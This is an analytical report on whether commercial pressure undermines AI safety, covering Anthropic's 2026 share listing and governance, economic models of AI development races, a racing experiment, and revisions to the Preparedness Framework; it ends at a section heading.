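Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in June 2026 that the large upfront cost of training models was driving companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. Some critics conclude that only companies that try to maximise profit can stay at the frontier.

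According to one argument, only technology giants and very large investors can supply enough capital, and these have shareholders of their own. Microsoft would struggle to justify spending billions on a model that its developer might shelve for altruistic reasons. It could back a less cautious developer instead, or build its own model. A developer that put safety ahead of profit would then lose its compute, and its researchers would leave for places that had more. On this view, unusual corporate structures have survived only because they haven't yet cost investors much.

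OpenAI's experience supports the argument that investors can put pressure on AI companies. In 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank planned to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, but could halve that amount if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

Anthropic's listing is harder to reconcile with it. The company warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with its long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also told them they would have almost no say. Investors still ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report.

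Investors often accept shares with little voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. Such a discount is hard to measure because technology shares were falling at the time of the sale.

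So investors will fund a company that openly reserves the right to put other goals before profit, at least while they expect it to make large profits anyway. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so a company with the same rules and flat sales would be a much better test of the critics' argument.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed (Anthropic, 2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic announced on 20 November that the banks running the sale had used an option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the public offering to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about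 $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. They closed at $88.91 the next day and dipped below the listing price on 25 November.

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. The seven co-founders can't sell most of their shares for a year.

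These terms make it harder for an employee to profit from inside knowledge of a model release, but they also focus attention on particular dates. Up to 1.7 billion shares become eligible for sale shortly after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. That is well over the number sold in the listing, and the timing gives employees and early investors a shared interest in good news early in 2027.

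On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Amodei said, according to Hindustan Times. He added that the company's stronger finances increased its resolve. Investors cannot enforce that promise in court. How well the promise holds depends on who can replace Anthropic's managers and whether the company can do without the investors and employees it disappoints.

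### Public benefit law and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. These duties give directors a defence if shareholders sue over a costly delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning that its purpose could lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities.

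The law allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. Directors generally meet their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve, and a board could defend a fast release as serving the public too. Only shareholders, not members of the public who fear the technology, can sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough.

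A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk founded xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, but the company dropped the status in 2024. Under Delaware's usual rules, Anthropic's board would have to propose the change and shareholders would have to approve it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power over that board because it elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees serving in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

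The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would, and all four would have to vote together to outvote the other three. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to form a majority on their own.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, which keeps shareholders out of the process. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power does not expire. However, when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule applies to the listed company's general vote, outside shareholders could not use it without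 the founders' support.

### The founders' vote and their pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder also owns ordinary shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. The seven would therefore have about 61% of the vote if they voted together.

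The special share lets the founders defeat a hostile takeover or a shareholder campaign to replace those three directors. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so four of them could outvote Dario Amodei. If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. If the joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

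Founder control doesn't affect the trust's four seats or prevent the founders from choosing speed. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* points out that nobody knows what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The OpenAI episode suggests that formal power might not be enough, because a board that dismissed Amodei would still need staff to stay and suppliers to cooperate.

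Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing and kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. After giving away 80%, a founder would have about $4 billion left. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the founder about $400 million, compared with about $2 billion on the full holding.

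The other $1.6 billion of that loss would fall on the causes the founder intends to support. Someone who expects to do a lot of good with $16 billion still has a reason to want it to become $20 billion. The pledges therefore make personal wealth a weaker motive, but leave the founders with a charitable reason to want a higher share price. The special share carries no claim on profits, so they can give their money away without giving up control.

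The founders also still own most of what they have promised to give away. About 2% of Amodei's disclosed holding, or 4.6 million shares, is in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money or shares for later gifts to charity.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI began as a charity and later put its business in a subsidiary that limited investors' returns. In 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest.

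OpenAI first proposed to end the charity's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. Investors got rid of the limit on their profits, but the attorneys general preserved much of the charity's authority.

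OpenAI's foundation formally has more power than Anthropic's trust, because it chooses the company's whole board. It also has a much larger financial interest. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), which made the foundation's stake worth about $130 billion. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value would leave the foundation with less money for charity. After the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so the foundation provided little outside oversight.

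| Company | Who controls the choice of directors | Public benefit corporation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, founders for three | Yes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes in 2025 | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | No |

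The founders of Google, Meta and SpaceX can ignore a shareholder revolt, but no separate body with a public mission chooses any of the companies' directors. Page and Brin can delay a Gemini model even if that lowers Alphabet's profits, but they can also release it early.

Their companies' records give little reason to equate founder control with caution. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google went public under the motto "Don't be evil" and later faced two federal privacy cases, one of which ended in a $22.5 million penalty. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times, after resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject for years. These outside shareholders wanted more safety, and Zuckerberg's votes allowed the company to resist them.

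### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Founders with a majority of the votes can outvote other shareholders, which is a common reply to worries about shareholder pressure. But they still face pressure from their own financial interests, which the pledges reduce but don't remove, and from the need for compute.

Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, almost all of it without general voting rights. Their influence comes from their business with Anthropic. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Supplier contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money towards the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such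 as Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times.

A supplier could therefore put pressure on Anthropic without casting a vote. Zinner found no evidence that any has done so. Suppliers also have reason to be careful, because Anthropic is among their largest customers and could take future orders to a competitor.

The listing made it easier for Anthropic to resist pressure from shareholders. The money it raised and its September reserves total about $249 billion. Even with no revenue, that would cover its compute commitments for roughly two and a half years, though not salaries or other costs. Amodei's claim that stronger finances support the company's resolve is plausible for that period. After that, however many votes the founders have, they will need much higher revenue or new investors.

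### What the fall in AI shares changed

Anthropic listed in a falling market. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 4.4% in the week before trading began, and Nvidia's shares fell even after its earnings beat analysts' expectations. On 18 November, eight of the year's ten largest US listings were trading below their offer prices, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at the investment firm Man Group, said investors had hoped the listing would revive the data-centre boom, but that it "just didn't deliver".

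Despite the fall, Anthropic raised a record sum by selling shares above its advertised price range. It keeps that money if the share price drops, but its shareholders lose. If the price dropped from the first day's close of $97.17 to the offer price of $83, a founder with 240 million shares would lose $3.4 billion on paper, and employees who can't yet sell would lose in proportion to their holdings.

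A lower valuation reduces the growth that new investors need. In the earlier calculation, a fall from $2 trillion to $1.1 trillion cuts it from 50% a year to 33%. Before the listing, Amodei told JPMorgan Chase's chief executive that the best advice Anthropic had received was never to let its valuation exceed what the company was really worth. A lower price would put less pressure on managers, although people who had already paid more would still want to recover their money.

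OpenAI is more exposed to a lasting fall in share prices, because its losses are larger and it doesn't plan to list until 2027. Its managers might respond by rushing out products to win investors back. But investors who had lost faith in AI would also pay for fewer chips, which could make it harder for companies to move fast even if they were more anxious to do so.

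## What does economic theory say about profit, competition and safety?

A company can develop AI quickly and still pay for every safety test that is worth its cost. Economists expect companies to pay for fewer tests when other people would bear part of the harm. Competition can make this shortfall larger or smaller, depending on who pays for accidents and how much the winning company gains.

### Harm that falls on other people

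An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. Suppose a $20 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so society as a whole would gain. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the measure would save it $5 million, so a company that cares only about profit would skip the measure.

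Liability law can correct this by making the company compensate victims, provided they can prove who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. A company with $1 billion of assets can lose at most $1 billion, so the measure would save it at most $10 million, and the company still wouldn't buy it. A company with $10 billion of assets would have to pay in full, so the measure would save it the whole $50 million. Commercial success can therefore improve safety by giving a company more to lose in court. This stops working for the largest disasters, because no company is rich enough to compensate millions of victims.

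Reputation gives developers a reason to make models safer when customers would hear about an accident, trace it to a particular model and leave. Customers' demand for reliability encourages safety even without a scandal, but mainly when the customers themselves suffer the harm. A business whose coding agent deletes its database will pay for a better agent. But if criminals use the same agent to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's losses don't reduce what anyone will pay for the model, because the hospital isn't the customer.

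Safety work can also help people who don't pay for it. A company that publishes a good way to test models helps its rivals as well, so it has less reason to develop one than the industry as a whole does.

### Businesses that compete on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. The provider isn't directly harmed, but it can charge more for a safer model.

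The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and the agencies compete for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Much of its gain from those sales is a loss to the other agencies, which it doesn't take into account. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

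The size of the excess depends on three numbers: *m*, the number of competing businesses; γ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar their products are; and β, which measures how quickly accidents fall as safety data grow. As long as the businesses do some safety training themselves, the ratio of the actual safety level to the profit-maximising one is

[(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β)).

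With five businesses, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the ratio is about 1.53, so they aim for a level 53% higher than the one that maximises industry profit. Adding competitors may not always improve safety, however, because each new competitor also cuts the others' profits, and in Tsoy's model that reduces how much each business is willing to invest.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety training helps every customer, but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. Suppose customers pay flat subscription fees, the provider gets half the gain from each deal, and doubling the benefit takes four times as much safety data. If customers also do some safety training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The customers would be better off paying it to do more, but none does because each bargains separately.

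Anthropic and OpenAI are in the provider's position when other businesses build on their models. But Tsoy assumes a single provider, which can't lose customers to a safer or faster rival. Tsoy's model also covers only frequent, smaller errors that more training data can reduce. It is good evidence that profit can pay for fewer toxic or wrong answers, but it provides no evidence about the catastrophic risks that worry the companies' own leaders.

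### Races with one winner

In most models of AI races, the first company to build a very powerful system wins most of the benefit, and going faster means taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and influential example. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

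A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

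| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger here. But extra teams can reduce it if capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

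*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

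When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race (UChicago Harris, 2026). For example, suppose a rival's project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each firm would lose 100. A firm that stays out expects to lose 10. If it joins, it might raise the chance of disaster to 12%, but it also gets a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10 if there is no disaster. Its expected result is −12 + 0.5 × 0.88 × 10 = −7.6, so it joins. Without a race, both firms would have been better off, at zero.

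In the same model, giving each firm more resources, as growing revenue does, always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety because firms have enough to spend on both safety and capability. To apply this to the real industry, we would need to know whether the firms' expected payoff from AGI is positive, and AI experts disagree widely about the risks that would determine this.

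Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can help by convincingly committing to move slowly, because its rivals have less reason to rush and should slow down too. The firm would then lose less by delaying than in the earlier six-week example, in which rivals kept to their schedules.

These economic models probably exaggerate the reward for winning. Frontier AI companies already earn money from systems that aren't the best, and leads have lasted only months. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take fewer risks when a rival's win does them less harm, so a good income for the runner-up would make disaster less likely. The models would fit the industry better if Tom Brown of Anthropic is right that AI-driven research will turn a small lead into a lasting one.

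### A worked example: when does a larger prize increase risk?

The following model is an illustration, with no attempt to match real companies. Each of *n* firms picks a speed between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and the chance of disaster equals the winner's speed. A safe win pays the winner *V*, and a disaster costs every firm *D*. If firm *i* picks speed *sᵢ* and the total is *S*, its expected payoff is

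(*sᵢ*/*S*)(1 − *sᵢ*)*V* − *D* × (the sum of *sⱼ*²/*S* over all firms *j*).

Suppose all the firms have the same speed *s*, and one of them considers going slightly faster. Write *a* for (*n* − 1)/*n*. For each small unit of extra speed:

- a better chance of winning adds (*V*/*n*) × *a*(1 − *s*)/*s*;
- a greater chance of ruining its own win subtracts *V*/*n*;
- a greater chance of a disaster that hurts it subtracts *D*/*n*.

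In equilibrium the gain equals the losses, so *a*(1 − *s*)/*s* = 1 + *D*/*V*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *a*/(*a* + 1 + *D*/*V*).

Since all firms have the same speed, *s* is also the chance of disaster.

| Firms | *V* = *D*/10 | *V* = *D* | *V* = 10*D* | *D* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

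With two firms, the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 20% as the prize grows from a tenth of the loss to equal to it. If *D* is zero, however, *V* drops out of the formula, because doubling the prize doubles both what a firm gains by going faster and what it forfeits if a disaster ruins its win, and the two effects cancel. A larger prize therefore increases risk only when firms also fear a loss that does not grow with it.

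*Racing to the Precipice* has no separate term for the size of the prize, but the same rule applies if enmity is calculated from the payoffs. If a safe win is worth *V*, a rival's win is worth nothing and a disaster brings a loss of *D*, enmity equals *V*/(*V* + *D*). It rises from 0.09 when *V* is a tenth of *D* to 0.5 when they are equal. If a disaster brings no loss beyond missing the prize, *D* is zero and enmity is 1, however large the prize.

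Whether higher revenue makes companies take more risk therefore depends partly on what they stand to lose. Some losses grow with the business. A disaster could wipe out most of Anthropic's value, which would be a far larger loss at a valuation of $1.5 trillion than at $61.5 billion. Other losses stay the same, such as the founders' lives and the harm to other people that they care about. As the potential profit grows, these fixed losses count for less in a decision that weighs them against money.

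If all the firms slowed down by the same proportion, each would keep its chance of winning and disaster would become less likely. No firm slows down by itself, because it alone would become less likely to win, while its rivals would share the benefit of the lower risk. *D* also includes only what the firms themselves would lose, so people outside the race would want an even lower speed.

Making the firm that causes a disaster pay for it lowers the risk somewhat more than a loss that falls on every firm. If only the winner owes damages *L*, and there is no other loss, the equilibrium speed becomes [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × *V*/(*V* + *L*). With two firms, damages equal to the prize lower the chance of disaster to 17%, compared with 20% for a shared loss of the same size. Damages of ten times the prize lower it to 3%, though few companies could pay them.

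Tan's *The Suicide Region* finds a much larger difference between shared loss and private liability in a model of the United States and China, where each side chooses when to act and gains from acting first. The shared loss doesn't affect either side's decision, because both suffer it whoever acts first, but enough private liability makes waiting worthwhile again. In the worked example, by contrast, a firm that slows down makes disaster a little less likely, so even a shared loss has some influence. Which assumption is better depends on whether a company's caution prevents accidents or a rival causes them instead.

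In the worked example, a firm with no competitors would go as slowly as possible, because it would win anyway and the example ignores the benefits of getting AI sooner. In reality, companies have bills to pay, and delay also harms patients who need a new drug.

### Races in which firms can respond to each other

The worked example treats a race as a single decision, but real companies see each other's models and adjust. Economists know that repeated contact can support cooperation, because each side can punish the other later.

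*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In the model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises.

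The result depends on how the risk compares with the extra profit growth from racing. In a simplified case, the risk is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. Racing at full speed for a year raises a firm's profits by 10%, a racing rival lowers them by 4%, and the threshold rises at half that speed. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race, and by 3% a year with no risk if both keep pace with the threshold.

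When the yearly risk of disaster is below about 3%, the firms race, because the extra growth outweighs the danger to their profits. Between 3% and 5%, both racing and pacing are stable outcomes. A firm does best by pacing if it expects its rival to pace in response, and by racing if its rival will race regardless. Above 5%, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival is determined to race. The 5% limit is half of the 10% growth that a firm gets from its own racing, because it gives up half of that growth when it paces.

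Multiplying both firms' profits by ten would not move these limits, because a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, as in the worked example with *D* = 0. But if capability raised profits twice as quickly (20% from a firm's own racing and minus 8% from a rival's), the limits would double to 6% and 10%. A yearly risk of 4%, which previously allowed pacing, would then lead to a race. If safety research improved instead, so that the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the original limits would fall to 1.2% and 2%. Revenue could therefore make a race more likely if it reflects rapidly growing returns to capability, or less likely if it pays for faster safety research.

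The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. Outsiders might reasonably object to any of these limits, since a 3% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 26% over a decade.

The middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model bears on whether racing is unavoidable, because there each firm would willingly pace if it were confident that the other would too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats competition between national economies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Each economy's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and pausing always lowers it. But this formula leaves out the possibility of disaster, which is the main reason to slow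 down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, finds that the advantage of being first can cause companies to release AI too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. Competition can also make a company too slow, because it may wait to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. Frontier models are often built in similar ways, so on this account early release is the more likely problem.

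### Not knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between teams and finds that they are safest when none of them knows who is ahead. A team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut precautions to protect its lead. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because the firms in their model need to see each other's progress to know whether the others are keeping to an informal agreement.

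The paper adds a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the simplified case above, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about five and a half years if the disaster risk is 4%, but only up to about ten months if the risk is 3.2%, just above the lower limit. Secrecy is therefore most damaging to pacing when firms are already close to preferring a race.

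The two conclusions conflict because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once. A team can use information about its rivals to decide how much risk to take, but it can't punish a rival or reward its restraint. Frontier AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to one another, so the repeated model seems a better guide for them. It would fit less well near the end of a race, if one company expected its next system to give it a lead that nobody could challenge.

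### What people did in a racing experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired each with a stranger. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose every round between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half.

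Each player earned 1 point a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest received another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

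The design follows earlier theory in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe developers move faster and avoid a cost that safe ones pay, but risk a personal setback. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round onward and the expected earnings in a nine-round race, which are calculated from the rules.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
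| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At 10%, two reckless players did about as well as two careful ones, so choosing Unsafe was reasonable. At 90%, two reckless players could expect to lose almost everything, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe was tempting because a player facing someone who always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, at a 10% risk of a setback. That player could expect to earn about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

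The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players took no fewer risks at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing early results. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices was only just statistically significant, and was no longer clear once they accounted for other differences between players. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

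Unplanned analyses suggest that people copied each other. In one, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. But the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance under the type of model the researchers had registered in advance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. It comes mainly from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where the effect was significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but that wasn't significant either.

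The experiment always had two players and a prize of 100 points, so it can't test the predictions that matter most for growing AI revenue, that more rivals or a larger prize would increase risk-taking. Earlier experiments on other contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, give some support to the idea that prizes matter, since participants took more risks when the winner took a larger share. The two-player experiment also left out the harm to outsiders that makes AI races a public concern, because all of the danger fell on the players themselves.

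Players in the experiment also had no customers to lose. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that the public may discover a developer's unsafe behaviour and stop buying its products. In the experiment, a player facing a careful opponent earned 2.4 points from an Unsafe round and 1 from a Safe one. If a player whose unsafe choice was discovered lost that round's income, Safe would be the better choice for the round only if the chance of discovery exceeded 58%. A much smaller chance would be enough if the player also lost the 100-point prize.

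## Has revenue growth weakened companies' safety practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened written safety promises while their revenue grew. But in 2026, with more revenue than ever, OpenAI paused training and withheld a finished model over safety concerns. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it wouldn't relax its limits on military use.

Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, the rules companies publish on which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The table lists the main events alongside revenue at the time.

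| Date | What the company did | Its revenue at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widened an exception to its pause promise and allowed longer gaps between full risk assessments | Run rate of no more than about $1 billion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gave itself the option of lowering safeguards if a rival was careless | $3.7 billion in 2024, $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pause promise | Run rate of $14 billion |
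| February 2026 | Anthropic refused to relax its military limits | Run rate of $14 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | $10 billion in the third quarter |
| September 2026 | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | $10 billion in the third quarter |

Revenue rose throughout, so the decisions that made the company more careful and those that made it less careful all coincided with growth. The dates alone can't show that revenue caused any of them. The first loosening also came when Anthropic was still a small business.

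### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that scale with two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could create an entirely new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

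Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI can release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI also scored its own models under the old rules, so the change is smaller than it seems.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception for rivals. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

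There is a reasonable argument for such an exception. Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards, raising the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 3%. An equally capable OpenAI model without safeguards might then raise it only to 3.2%, because attackers would already have most of the help they need. OpenAI's safeguards would prevent 0.2 percentage points of risk, compared with 2 points if the rival's model didn't exist.

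Every company can reason this way. If each one only has to be a little safer than the most careless, one bad release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions limit that decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI didn't need the exception for its most dangerous release so far, GPT-6 Astra, which was its first Critical model. When it put Astra on sale in September 2026, it argued that the model's own safeguards were good enough, regardless of what OpenAI's rivals were doing.

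Other changes in the 2025 revision were mixed for safety. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary, on the grounds that such harms don't meet its definition of severe. It also began to track AI self-improvement as a separate risk and to write reports on whether its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed the attention to misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI never specified how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

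### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

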